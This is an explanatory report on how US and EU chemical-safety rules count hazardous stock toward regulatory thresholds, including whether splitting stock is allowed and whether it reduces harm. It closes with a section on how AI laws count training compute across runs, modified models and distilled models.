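EPA's two units are reasonable for a plant where one tank is likely to fail at a time, but they are less consistent with each other for co-located vessels. In the third row of the table, the tanks count as one process only because a single accident could involve both, yet the worst case assumes that one of them stays intact. The "worst case" is more useful as a standard scenario for comparing plants than as an upper limit on what could escape.

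The result can also affect the operator's duties, because Program 1, the level with the fewest requirements, is open only to a process whose worst-case release would not reach the public. A plant with two 8,000-pound tanks might pass that test where a plant with one 16,000-pound tank would fail, though EPA's overall program would still cover both plants.

### The 2026 proposal

EPA announced the proposed revisions on February 13, 2026, according to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). It later extended the comment deadline from April 10 to May 11. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that EPA had received about 31,000 comments and was still reviewing the proposal, with a final rule expected late in the year. EPA appears not to have issued one by early December,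 so the existing rules still apply. J. J. Keller's *EPA releases 2026 regulatory agenda* (2026) lists a final Risk Management Program action for January 2027, but for a separate periodic review.

The proposal aims partly to bring EPA's program closer to OSHA's standard, but the two would still count differently. EPA's published amendments do not change the definitions of a process or a stationary source, section 68.115, or the list of thresholds. EPA would still count butane and propane separately, and the duties it imposes would still begin only above the threshold.

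A proposed amendment could change which stocks count. EPA excludes fuel that a retail facility holds for sale. A business is a retail facility if it earns more than half of its income from direct sales to end users or sells more than half of its fuel through a cylinder exchange program. The current rule measures income over the previous calendar or fiscal year. The proposal would add the previous 12 months as a third option. EPA would also require the business to keep its choice for at least three years, to prevent "gamesmanship of time periods to avoid regulation".

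A propane dealer might make 55 percent of its income from end users in one calendar year but only 45 percent in the fiscal year. It can use the calendar year and leave all its propane out of the count. If the figures were reversed a year later, the current wording would seem to let it switch to the fiscal year and stay exempt. Under the proposal, it would have to keep using the calendar year, so its propane would count.

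## May an operator divide its stock to stay below a threshold?

In the United States, an operator may divide its stock to stay below a threshold, as long as the division is physical. A plant with 16,000 pounds of ammonia can keep it as two stocks of 8,000 pounds, each below the 10,000-pound threshold, and have no duties under OSHA's standard or EPA's program. No pipe or hose may connect the two stocks, and they must be far enough apart, or well enough shielded, that one accident could not involve both.

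OSHA even suggests dividing stock in *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, an appendix to the standard. It tells smaller businesses with limited resources that they can order smaller shipments and hold less than the threshold quantity. If that is not feasible, they can spread the chemical over several places on the site, chosen so that a release in one would not cause a release in another. OSHA calls this a practical way to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

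The appendix is only advice, but OSHA confirms the exemption in its 2024 directive to inspectors, which the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development reproduces. An employer may hold more than a threshold quantity in total and still be exempt if it separates the chemical into lots that are each below the threshold and are neither interconnected nor co-located. OSHA has long held this view. It cites a letter from September 1992, about six months after it issued the standard, and it also covered the question in its 1994 directive, according to SAFTENG's *Is "dispersal of inventory" an accepted method to maintain inventories BELOW PSM/RMP*, a page for safety professionals.

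EPA likewise does not require a company to add together drums kept in several storage areas if a release in one area could not affect the others. But it counts separate vessels as one process if a single event could release the contents of both, "including an event that is external to both vessels".

### Separating by distance

OSHA sets no minimum distance between stocks, so an employer who relies on distance has to justify its own figure.

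An operator that complies with a fire code may still have to count separated stock together. In one of OSHA's examples, a company fills propane cylinders for barbecue grills. The site meets the fire code for liquefied petroleum gas, and the finished cylinders stand in a building remote from the bulk tanks and the filling line. OSHA counts the tanks and the filling line as one process because an underground pipe joins them. The finished cylinders are part of that process if one accident could involve both. Even if they are separate, they can form a covered process of their own once they hold 10,000 pounds of propane, which takes a little over 500 cylinders.

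OSHA may exempt a remote facility where nobody is permanently stationed, regardless of how much it holds. A distant corner of a larger plant would not qualify. OSHA's example is a water treatment plant four miles from the main facility, which uses one-ton cylinders of chlorine. A single full cylinder exceeds OSHA's chlorine threshold of 1,500 pounds, but the standard does not apply because workers spend only about 14.5 hours a week there.

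This exemption suits a rule that protects employees, but it doesn't protect people who live near the remote plant. EPA's threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, so two connected cylinders could still bring the plant under EPA's program.

### Separating by barriers

A barrier can separate two stocks if it works without any person or device needing to act during the accident. OSHA calls such barriers passive safeguards and requires them to be well designed and reliable. Examples include blast-resistant walls and dikes that contain a spill. Sprinklers, self-closing fire doors, shutoff valves and written procedures do not count, because a person or device must act for them to work. For its rule on these controls, OSHA cites an interpretation by its head of compliance programs, Miles (1997), in *Akzo-Nobel Chemicals*.

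OSHA treats two processes connected by pipes as one, even when nobody expects a release in one to cause a release in the other. In its example, Process A holds more than a threshold quantity of flammable liquid and feeds Process B through narrow pipes. Process B holds less than the threshold and stands some distance away behind fire walls. The employer could remove the pipes, but it would then have to bring the liquid to Process B some other way. If workers carried it in drums, spills might become more likely.

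Keeping a chemical in small containers does not divide the stock either, if the containers are stored together. In another example, a warehouse keeps formaldehyde in a specially built storage vault, in bottles of four liters or less that together exceed the threshold. OSHA counts the bottles as one process because one fire could involve them all. The vault may separate the formaldehyde from the rest of the warehouse, but not the bottles from each other. By the same reasoning, two vaults might count as separate processes if each held less than the threshold and a fire in one could not reach the other.

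### The hydrogen fluoride warehouse

OSHA explained its position on distance and barriers most fully in a letter to Fluoro-Seal International, a Houston company that treats plastic bottles with hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and toxic gas. The threshold for hydrogen fluoride is 1,000 pounds. According to OSHA (2014), each of the company's facilities kept 24 cylinders of 80 pounds each in an open, single-story warehouse. The cylinders stood on two racks on opposite sides of the building, at least 120 feet apart.

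Each rack held 12 cylinders, or 960 pounds, and a thirteenth would have taken it to 1,040. Neither rack reached the threshold if they were separate processes, but a single process would have held 1,920 pounds. The company asked about several factors that might make the racks separate processes.

| Possible separation | OSHA's answer |
|---|---|
| The strength of the cylinders, which meet a federal transport standard | Not enough, because they would fail in a fire that engulfed the warehouse |
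| 120 feet of open floor | Not enough, because the same fire could reach both racks |
| The building's sprinklers | Do not count, because they are an active control |
| A concrete block wall, at least eight feet high, in front of each rack | Not enough unless it separates the racks completely and has a suitable fire rating |
| A fire-rated wall up to the ceiling | Acceptable |

OSHA therefore added the racks together and applied its standard. It relied on an evaluation a contractor wrote for EPA in 2011 to determine how the cylinders would behave in a fire. OSHA repeats the example in the 2024 directive but is slightly more cautious about the last row, now saying that a full-height, fire-rated wall "may be" an effective barrier.

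The company also asked how unlikely an accident had to be before an employer could ignore it. It had considered the collapse of the building but not a nuclear bomb. OSHA replied that an employer must consider hazards that could reasonably be expected to cause a release, which for this warehouse included, at a minimum, a fire throughout the building.

One wall between the racks might not have been enough, because the facilities also used hydrogen fluoride in treatment areas at least 120 feet from the racks. These areas held 160 or 320 pounds in total. If a treatment area with 160 pounds was on the same side of the wall as a full rack, that side would hold 1,120 pounds, still above the threshold. The company would have had to enclose the treatment area too, or remove two cylinders from the rack, leaving 960 pounds on that side.

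This answer is hard to reconcile with OSHA's example of the two ammonia tanks, where OSHA asked only whether a release from one tank could cause a release from the other. Hydrogen fluoride does not burn, so a leak at one rack would not burst cylinders 120 feet away. OSHA counted the racks together because a fire elsewhere in the building could reach both, which is close to EPA's rule on external events. The two answers are consistent if OSHA regards a warehouse fire as reasonable to expect and a crane falling across two outdoor tanks as too remote, but OSHA does not draw that distinction itself. An employer with stock under one roof should assume that OSHA will take a building fire into account.

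### Limiting the amount on site

An operator can also stay below a threshold by keeping less of the chemical than its equipment could hold. Miles (1994), writing for OSHA, considered a company that kept only 5,000 pounds of ammonia in a tank with room for 20,000. The pipes and equipment that the tank supplied could hold another 2,000. OSHA's standard would not apply as long as the process never reached 10,000 pounds.

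The employer has to be able to prove this. Miles asked for an effective control program and expected documents on both current and past operations, but left their form to the employer. Delivery receipts, daily tank readings and a written maximum fill level would be obvious choices. These records matter more than the reading on the day of an inspection, because an inspector who finds 5,000 pounds in the tank learns little about how much it held over the previous month.

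OSHA accepts a written procedure for limiting how much a tank holds, but not for separating two connected tanks. An instruction to keep a valve shut leaves all of the chemical in place, and a single mistake can release it. If workers follow an instruction to stop filling at 5,000 pounds, the other 15,000 pounds are never on the site. Workers can also exceed a fill limit, but the standard applies once the tank holds a threshold quantity.

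OSHA counts the contents of interconnected tanks together, even if the operator uses only one tank at a time. OSHA (1995) reviewed plans for a chlorine store with 12 connected tanks of 1,200 pounds each, below the 1,500-pound threshold. The operator would pump from one tank at a time, but OSHA counted all 14,400 pounds because the tanks were interconnected. The operator's lawyer argued that a release larger than the threshold was not reasonably foreseeable. OSHA answered that the threshold determines where the standard applies and is not an estimate of how much would escape.

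A stock that rises and falls is difficult to manage this way. In OSHA's example of the aerosol warehouse, the amount of propellant is sometimes above 10,000 pounds and sometimes below. Every part of the safety program must be in place whenever the total reaches the threshold, so in practice the warehouse would need to maintain the program all year or cap its stock.

A company might also keep its own tanks small and draw the chemical from a delivery vehicle. Like EPA, OSHA generally does not count a tank truck that is still attached to its tractor, but does count a tank car that a railroad has left on the company's private track. If the car holds a threshold quantity, it and all connected equipment containing the chemical become a covered process, however little that equipment can hold. The company must include the car in its inspection and maintenance program even if another firm owns it.

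An operator can stay below a threshold by diluting a chemical before it reaches the storage tank. OSHA lists hydrogen peroxide at concentrations of 52 percent or more, with a threshold of 7,500 pounds. In its example, a truck driver delivers a 60 percent solution and adds water on the way to the tank, diluting it below 52 percent. The standard does not apply because less than 7,500 pounds of the stronger solution is in the process at any moment. The dilution also reduces the hazard, since the plant never stores the more dangerous solution.

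### Dividing ownership

Transferring part of a connected stock to an affiliated company does not reduce the count if both parts are on contiguous land. OSHA gives the example of two affiliated companies whose connected processes contain the same chemical. Company A has more than the threshold quantity and Company B has less, but OSHA's standard covers both processes.

In a second example, Employer A makes hydrogen in a generator and pipes it to a storage tank that belongs to its affiliate, Employer B. Employer A also runs a backup supply elsewhere on Employer B's property. Ownership of the pipe changes at the boundary between the two employers, and equipment on the pipe stops hydrogen from flowing back to the generator. The system as a whole holds more than the 10,000-pound threshold.

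OSHA treats it as one covered process despite the change of ownership and the equipment that prevents backflow. Both employers are responsible for complying, though they may agree by contract on who does what. In Germany, a chemical company could apparently separate its stock from that of a subsidiary next door even if it kept most of the subsidiary's shares.

OSHA's answers refer to "affiliated" employers but do not define the word, so it is unclear how large a stake or how close a business relationship two companies need before their stocks count together. As under the Seveso Directive, two independent companies on either side of a fence seem to be outside the rule.

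### Duties that remain below the threshold

An operator that stays below the thresholds by dividing its stock does not have to carry out OSHA's hazard analysis, audit its compliance at least every three years as OSHA requires, or prepare EPA's risk management plan. The general duty clause of the Clean Air Act still applies to it.

According to EPA's *General Duty Clause Fact Sheet* (2020), the clause requires an operator to identify the hazards of a release with appropriate assessment techniques, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimize the consequences of any release. These duties have been in force since November 1990 and cover any extremely hazardous substance, including those not on EPA's list.

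In the fact sheet, EPA addresses operators who no longer have to file a plan because they have lowered their stock and, they believe, their risk. The clause still applies to them if they use such a substance "in any amount". An operator with two separate 8,000-pound ammonia tanks must still work out what a leak could do and keep the tanks in good condition.

The clause is much less specific than the regulations. EPA acknowledges that nobody can check compliance with it against a regulation or submitted data. It advises operators to follow their industry's codes and standards, allow for anything unusual about their own site, and learn from accidents elsewhere. In one of its examples, a facility installed water sprinklers where it stored chemicals that react with water. The clause required a fire suppression system suited to the chemicals, even though no threshold was involved.

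Congress modeled the clause on a similar one in OSHA's statute. According to EPA, OSHA's clause applies when an employer has failed to remove a hazard that the employer or its industry recognizes, that is likely to cause death or serious harm, and that can feasibly be reduced. An inspector therefore has to argue what a careful operator would have done, whereas under the full regulations the inspector can ask to see the hazard analysis and cite the operator for not having one.

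The penalties can still be substantial. When EPA published the fact sheet, it could seek up to $48,192 for each day of violation, a maximum adjusted every year for inflation. OSHA's narrower standards on storing ammonia, flammable liquids and liquefied petroleum gas may also apply to a stock below the process safety threshold. But an operator below the threshold does not file a risk management plan, most of which would be public, so its neighbors may not know that the chemical is there.

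### The case for and against permitting division

Both agencies wrote their rules to prevent large releases, and a genuine division makes a large release less likely. With an effective wall across the hydrogen fluoride warehouse, a fire on one side would release the contents of one rack instead of two. The exemption gives the company a reason to pay for the wall. The Seveso Directive counts the whole site, except for small isolated lots under the 2% rule, so the same wall would not normally change the company's total.

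Dividing stock also gives small businesses a cheaper way to reduce risk. A company with a few employees might find it easier to build a second shed than to run a full safety program, and the shed may do more to prevent a catastrophe than paperwork the employees don't have time to maintain.

OSHA recommends both reducing a stock and spreading it out in the same passage of its appendix, but spreading it out is less effective. A company that cuts its stock of ammonia from 16,000 pounds to 8,000 has less to release, whereas splitting the 16,000 pounds between two places leaves the total unchanged and adds a second place where a leak can begin. Smaller shipments also have a drawback. A plant that uses 12,000 pounds a month could take one delivery of that size or three of 4,000, but with three, its workers connect and disconnect the hose three times as often.

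Because the agencies count by process, they also set no limit on the total a site may hold. The safety of a large divided stock therefore depends on the tanks actually being separate and on the operator keeping each one below the threshold.

The operator is the first to judge whether the tanks are separate, and often the only one. EPA expects the operator to use its "best judgment", with a sound technical and scientific basis, and to be able to document the decision. But an operator that stays below the threshold does not have to send that documentation to either agency.

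An operator's judgment can differ widely from the regulator's, as Fluoro-Seal's did. The company thought each unconnected cylinder could be a separate process, however close it stood to the others. On that reading, a warehouse with a thousand cylinders, holding 80,000 pounds of hydrogen fluoride in total, would never reach the 1,000-pound threshold. Fluoro-Seal asked OSHA, but another operator with the same view might not have.

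The case for permitting division is therefore stronger when the separation is built into the site, because an inspector can still examine a fire wall or measure the distance between two tanks years later. The case is weaker when the exemption depends on keeping a tank half empty, because a new manager or one large delivery can quickly change that. The agencies could reduce this problem without banning division, by requiring operators who rely on it to file a short explanation of why their stocks are separate and how they keep each one below the threshold.

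## Do operators split stock in practice, and does it reduce harm?

Some operators arrange their stock to stay below a threshold, but there appears to be no published count of how many. Whether this reduces harm depends mainly on how fast harm grows with the size of a release, and on whether one accident can reach more than one tank.

### Evidence that operators split their stock

The most direct evidence is a survey for the European Commission, *F-SEVESO Study of the effectiveness of the Seveso II Directive* (Salvi, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2008). It collected questionnaires from 102 companies and industry associations, 33 public authorities and 20 other organizations, including research centers and trade unions. A few respondents wrote that many sites manage their stock to avoid the higher-level duties, which often means more small stores and more transport. One authority knew of operators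 that had cut the quantity on site to stay outside the directive and then moved smaller loads more often.

Most industry respondents and most authorities said that compliance costs had not led companies to reorganize substantially to escape the directive, but most of the other organizations thought operators had reorganized to avoid the higher-level duties. Companies have a reason to deny avoidance, and outsiders may know less about how a site works, so the survey is better evidence that avoidance happens than of how often it happens. Extra stores lower the total counted under Seveso only if they are on separate sites or belong to separate operators.

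American enforcement cases add little evidence on whether operators split stock. According to SAFTENG's *EPA RMP & EPCRA citations @ cold storage facilities*, EPA treated two cold stores on opposite sides of a road as a single stationary source. The company faced penalties of $329,000 under the Risk Management Program and $90,000 under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. But one machine room apparently held more than the program's 10,000-pound threshold for ammonia by itself, so treating the stores as two sites would not have kept that room out of the program. Like the Motiva and Wynnewood cases, this was a dispute about where a process or a site ends, and none of the three is known to involve deliberate splitting.

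Two of OSHA's letters come closer to showing that operators split stock to stay below a threshold. Each of Fluoro-Seal's racks of hydrogen fluoride and each of the 12 connected chlorine tanks held somewhat less than the threshold for that chemical, which suggests that both operators had the threshold in mind. But OSHA counted each operator's stock as a whole.

If splitting were common, many sites would hold slightly less than a threshold quantity. Researchers would struggle to see this at the lowest threshold, because operators below it generally do not report their stock. It would be easier to see just below the upper-tier Seveso threshold, because lower-tier operators must tell the authorities what they hold. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which surveyed 27 countries about lower-tier sites in 2008 and 2009, remarked that some may hold quantities very close to the upper-tier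 threshold, but it gave no figures. Even a clear cluster would be hard to interpret, because it would also include companies that had reduced their stock rather than split it.

Trade advice can include both reducing stock and splitting it. EHS Daily Advisor's *Are you close?*, an article for safety managers, suggests that a company near an EPA threshold could use less of the substance, install a smaller tank, or move a tank so that a release from another process would no longer affect it. Moving the tank is splitting, because the plant still holds the same amount.

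Using less of a hazardous chemical, or replacing it with a safer one, removes some of the hazard. *Inherently Safer Plants*, by Kletz, describes the first approach as "what you don't have, can't leak". After the Bhopal accident, Kletz writes, many companies drastically cut their stocks of methyl isocyanate and similar chemicals, which had been convenient to store but not essential. Engineers can also redesign a process so that it holds less material at any moment. In theory, a reaction that makes 20,000 tonnes a year can run through a pipe 5 centimeters wide. For replacement, Kletz gives the example of coatings that harden under ultraviolet light and so need no flammable solvent.

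The savings from staying out of the upper tier are modest for a large company. Salvi and colleagues put the average cost of a safety report at €20,000 to €50,000, although one industry association cited an estimate of up to 50 person-months of work. Small companies seemed to find the duties harder to afford. Splitting is probably more common at small storage sites than at large chemical plants, because a second plant costs far more than a safety report, while a second shed may not.

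### A simple model of divided stock

Suppose an operator replaces one tank with two half-size tanks, far enough apart that one accident cannot involve both. In the illustrative model below, every tank is equally likely to fail, whatever its size, tanks fail independently, and a failed tank releases all its contents.

Harm grows as the released mass raised to a power, a. If a is 1, a release twice as large does twice the harm. If a is below 1, it does less than twice the harm, and if a is above 1, it does more. When one tank holds a mass M and has a chance p of failing each year, the expected harm per year is proportional to p × M^a. With the same stock in n equal tanks, it is proportional to

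n × p × (M/n)^a = n^(1−a) × p × M^a

Splitting the stock between two tanks therefore multiplies the expected harm by 2^(1−a). The table shows the expected harm relative to one full-size tank, and also covers an operator who gets rid of half the stock instead of splitting it.

| Value of a | Two half-size tanks | Four quarter-size tanks | One half-size tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
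| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Splitting the stock reduces average harm only if a is above 1, while getting rid of half the stock reduces it in every row. Whatever the value of a, the worst single release from two separate tanks is half as large as from one. A regulator whose main aim is to prevent catastrophes might reasonably accept more frequent small accidents in exchange for a smaller worst case.

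Risk assessors often treat failures in a similar way. *Design Optimization of Storage Facilities Taking Into Account the Domino Effect* uses Dutch guidelines that give every pressure vessel the same 5 in 10 million chance per year of losing its whole contents at once. According to *Frequencies of Accidents As Functions of Design Variables*, when there are many similar units, assessors sometimes multiply the accident frequency for one unit by the number of units.

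### How harm grows with the size of a release

In 1974, engineers at the British chemical company ICI often asked whether two small plants would be safer than one big one. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No 67* concluded that they would not be. Two plants have twice as many leaks. If each leak were half as large and did half the harm, the total harm would be the same, as in the model when a is 1. But many leaks would be more than half as large. Where a large plant has 4-inch pipes, two small ones would have 3-inch pipes, and a leaking joint on a 3-inch pipe releases almost as much as one on a 4-inch pipe. The small plants would also probably have sample and drain lines as wide as the large one's.

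ICI also thought that harm grows more slowly than size. One gallon of burning petrol can do almost as much damage as two, and one ton of ethylene nearly as much as two tons, which puts a well below 1. A big plant also cost less, perhaps £10 million compared with £13 million for two small ones, and the company could spend part of the difference on safety. ICI had seen more serious accidents and fires on its small plants than on its large ones, but it gave no accident figures, and the small plants may have been older or more numerous.

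The answer can be different for a toxic gas. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Hazardous Substance Storage Facilities* (Bernechea, Zamarripa and Arnaldos) models a store of 19 tonnes of chlorine with 18 people living 300 meters away. In its equations, the indoor concentration at that distance is proportional to the released mass to the power 0.74, so halving the release lowers the concentration by about 40 percent. The share of people who die can fall by much more or much less than 40 percent, because chlorine kills few people at low concentrations and nearly everyone at high ones. The table shows what the equations imply if people breathe the gas for the same time in each case.

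| Deaths from the full release | Deaths from half of it | Expected deaths with two half-size tanks, relative to one full-size tank |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of those exposed | 0.5% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 17% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 76% | 1.60 |

The same chemical can therefore behave as if a were above 1 or below it, depending on how far people are from the release. Splitting helps people far enough away that half the release would spare most of them, but not people so close that half would still kill most of them, because they now face twice as many releases. The neighbors whom EPA's program protects are more likely to be far enough away to benefit, while the workers whom OSHA's standard protects are more likely to be too close.

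A small chemical release can seriously harm nearby workers. On July 31, 2024, an ammonia release at a food plant in Sterling, Virginia, sent 33 workers to the hospital, four with serious injuries. AIHA's *CSB Publishes Report on Investigation of Anhydrous Ammonia Release in Virginia* (2025) puts the amount that escaped at about 275 pounds, while Safety+Health's *Safety board calls on chemical facilities to strengthen emergency response plans* puts it at around 170. Even the higher figure is less than 3 percent of the 10,000-pound threshold for ammonia. However, both figures cover only the ammonia that escaped, and the plant's whole stock may have been above the threshold.

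### When one fire can reach both tanks

The benefit of splitting disappears if one accident can empty both tanks. If a fire elsewhere in the building bursts them together, the whole stock escapes, just as it would from one large tank. If a failure in either tank always spreads to the other, releases of the whole stock are twice as frequent as with one large tank, because either tank can start one. The expected harm therefore doubles, whatever the value of a.

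Most real sites are somewhere in between. If q is the chance that a failure in one tank spreads to the other, the expected harm relative to one large tank is

(1 − q) × 2^(1−a) + 2q

When a is 1.5, splitting stops reducing harm once q exceeds about 23 percent. The co-location test is a rough check on q, because regulators accept two tanks as separate only if one accident is unlikely to involve both.

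Bernechea and Arnaldos calculated the risk of storing a total of 50 tonnes of propane in one to six tanks on a 1,200-square-meter site, with 100 people 300 to 430 meters away. The risk fell as they added tanks, up to five, and then rose sharply at six. With six, the tanks were so close together that burning gas from a 10-millimeter hole in one could reach the next and make it release all its propane at once.

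The fall in risk up to five tanks is weaker evidence for splitting than it looks. For each type of release, the calculation counts only the risk from the worst tank, so it leaves out the extra failures that come with extra tanks, which are the main drawback of splitting in the simple model. The chlorine study uses the same method and also assumes that accidents cannot spread between tanks, so its finding that risk keeps falling up to seven tanks is also weaker evidence than it looks. The jump in risk at six propane tanks is more convincing, because it appeared even though the method understates the risk of adding tanks.

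Small containers are no safer than one large one if they all burn together. ICI described a fire in a stack of drums where the liquid burned far faster than the same quantity would have in a tank, and the fire ignited buildings up to 75 meters away. In *Seveso III Directive*, FEA, the European aerosol industry's federation, points out that the directive counts liquefied gas in cans of up to a liter the same way as gas in a bulk tank, and says an accident with cans would clearly do less harm. That claim is easy to accept for a few pallets, but less so for a warehouse where one fire could reach every can.

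### Extra connections and deliveries

Each additional tank has its own valves, gauges and pipe joints. Kletz argues against unnecessary equipment because it can corrode, break or be used wrongly, and because many accidents happen during construction and maintenance.

The simple model counts only releases of a whole tank, so it leaves out small leaks. In the Dutch figures, a leak through a 10-millimeter hole is 20 times as likely as the sudden loss of everything in the tank. How fast the chemical escapes depends mostly on the size of the hole and the pressure, so a small tank leaks about as fast as a large one until it runs empty. Splitting the stock between two tanks doubles the expected number of these leaks without making each one much smaller, so it can nearly double the expected harm from them. In the chlorine study by Bernechea and colleagues, small leaks became the largest source of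 risk as the number of tanks grew, even without adding the tanks' risks together.

Smaller stocks can also mean more deliveries, each with its own chance of a mistake. In one incident that ICI reported, workers unloading a tanker of fuming sulfuric acid used a hose meant for a weaker grade of acid. It leaked after 45 minutes. They assumed the hose was in bad condition and fitted a new one of the same type, which leaked after 15 minutes. The size of the storage tank made no difference to either spill.

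Deliveries also move part of the risk onto public roads, which the plant's threshold does not cover. Respondents to the survey by Salvi and colleagues were evenly divided on whether this was a problem. Some pointed out that extra stores and journeys put at risk workers who had not been exposed before. This objection applies more strongly to spreading stock over several sites or ordering smaller loads than to separating two tanks on the same site, which need not change the number of deliveries.

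### Safety below the threshold

An operator that splits its stock may also drop the safety program that the law would have required. In the simple model with a at 1.5, splitting reduces expected harm to 0.71 of its earlier level. If the operator then took less care and each tank became 41 percent more likely to fail, expected harm would return to that earlier level.

Nobody has measured that effect directly, but people who work with the rules think they improve safety. In the same survey, 89 percent of industry respondents said that the Seveso requirements make sites recognizably safer than those outside the directive. One authority told the Joint Research Centre that upper-tier sites have more inherent risk, but that the actual risk may be greater at lower-tier sites because upper-tier operators manage risk better.

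The Joint Research Centre found that upper-tier sites, which hold larger stocks, reported about five times as many major accidents as lower-tier sites in 15 European countries between 1999 and 2008, assuming there were similar numbers of each. The larger stocks are probably part of the reason, but upper-tier sites may also run more complicated processes. The records for the early years often leave out the site's tier.

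The numbers of deaths were much closer, with 34 at upper-tier sites and 30 at lower-tier ones. Most of the lower-tier deaths came from one accident on May 13, 2000, when a fireworks depot in the Dutch city of Enschede exploded, killing 22 people and injuring 540. The depot held more than the lower-tier threshold but less than the upper-tier one, so the directive did not require it to have a safety report or an emergency plan.

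The operator at Enschede is not known to have split its stock. The European Union changed its criteria for explosives in 2003, and the store would probably have been in the upper tier under the new ones. This suggests that the old threshold was too high for what the store held. Thresholds also don't depend on whether people live nearby. One authority in the Joint Research Centre's survey estimated that perhaps 1 or 2 percent of lower-tier sites could seriously endanger the surrounding population, and another rated one in five of its lower-tier sites as potentially highly dangerous.

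## How do AI laws count training compute across runs, modified models and distilled models?

Laws on the most capable AI models also set thresholds, but for training compute instead of a stock. A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its answers. More parameters and more training data take more compute and tend to make a model more capable. Regulators therefore use compute to identify models of potential concern, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. Compute is also practical to use because a developer can measure it early in a project and outsiders can verify the figure (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, 2025).

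Developers train a model in stages, and people disagree about which stages should count. Pre-training is the long run on a large body of data that gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning is later training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting mainly pre-training, partly because research on how performance grows with compute is based on that stage. Casper and colleagues would count almost all the compute a developer uses on a project, including runs that it later discards. They expect developers to move work into whatever the rules leave out.

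### The European Union's cumulative count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. The provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack.

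A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) said that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the threshold was still 10^25 in the July 27 version of the Act, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article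 51* reproduces.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the detailed aggregation rule. As a general rule, a provider counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Like the Seveso Expert Group's answers, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The July 2025 version was still the only one on the Commission's web page for the guidelines in May 2026.

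| Use of compute | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not public | Yes |
| Training other weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Tests that only diagnose the model, such as evaluations | No |
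| Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |

For private synthetic data, the provider also counts the compute used to generate examples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

The exclusion for public data may let providers lower the count. Suppose a provider spends 5 × 10^24 operations generating data and 8 × 10^24 training on it. If the data stays private, the total is 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the provider publishes the data, only the 8 × 10^24 seems to count. The Commission excludes public data because it may be impossible to tell which public data is synthetic, but a provider can recognize its own. The guidelines do not address this case. To close a similar loophole, Casper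 and colleagues suggest that developers should still count the compute used to produce resources they had openly released themselves within, for example, the previous six months.

They would also exempt training that only makes a model safer, such as teaching it to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold never discourages such training. The Commission counts that training because it updates the model's parameters. The Commission's rule is easier to check, since much fine-tuning makes a model both safer and more useful.

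Providers can estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's design. For many large language models, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. With 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their top speed, the same training would take about 28 days.

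The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

Splitting training into several runs does not reset the compute count. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through all later development by or on behalf of the provider, including development after release. Providers must estimate the total compute before pre-training starts and keep tracking it afterward. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that they will.

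### Modifying another company's model

Many companies fine-tune models that someone else trained. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances.

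For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the limit that applies in this example when the figure is known. A company that exceeds the limit takes on duties only for its own modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too.

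Under the one-third test, a modified model can pass the 10^25 threshold without any company clearly having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company has added less than a third of the original compute, so it normally isn't a provider, and the first company did not do the extra training. The guidelines also don't cover a chain of companies that each add just under a third. The Commission could still designate the final model, or decide that a modification was significant despite its size.

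### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

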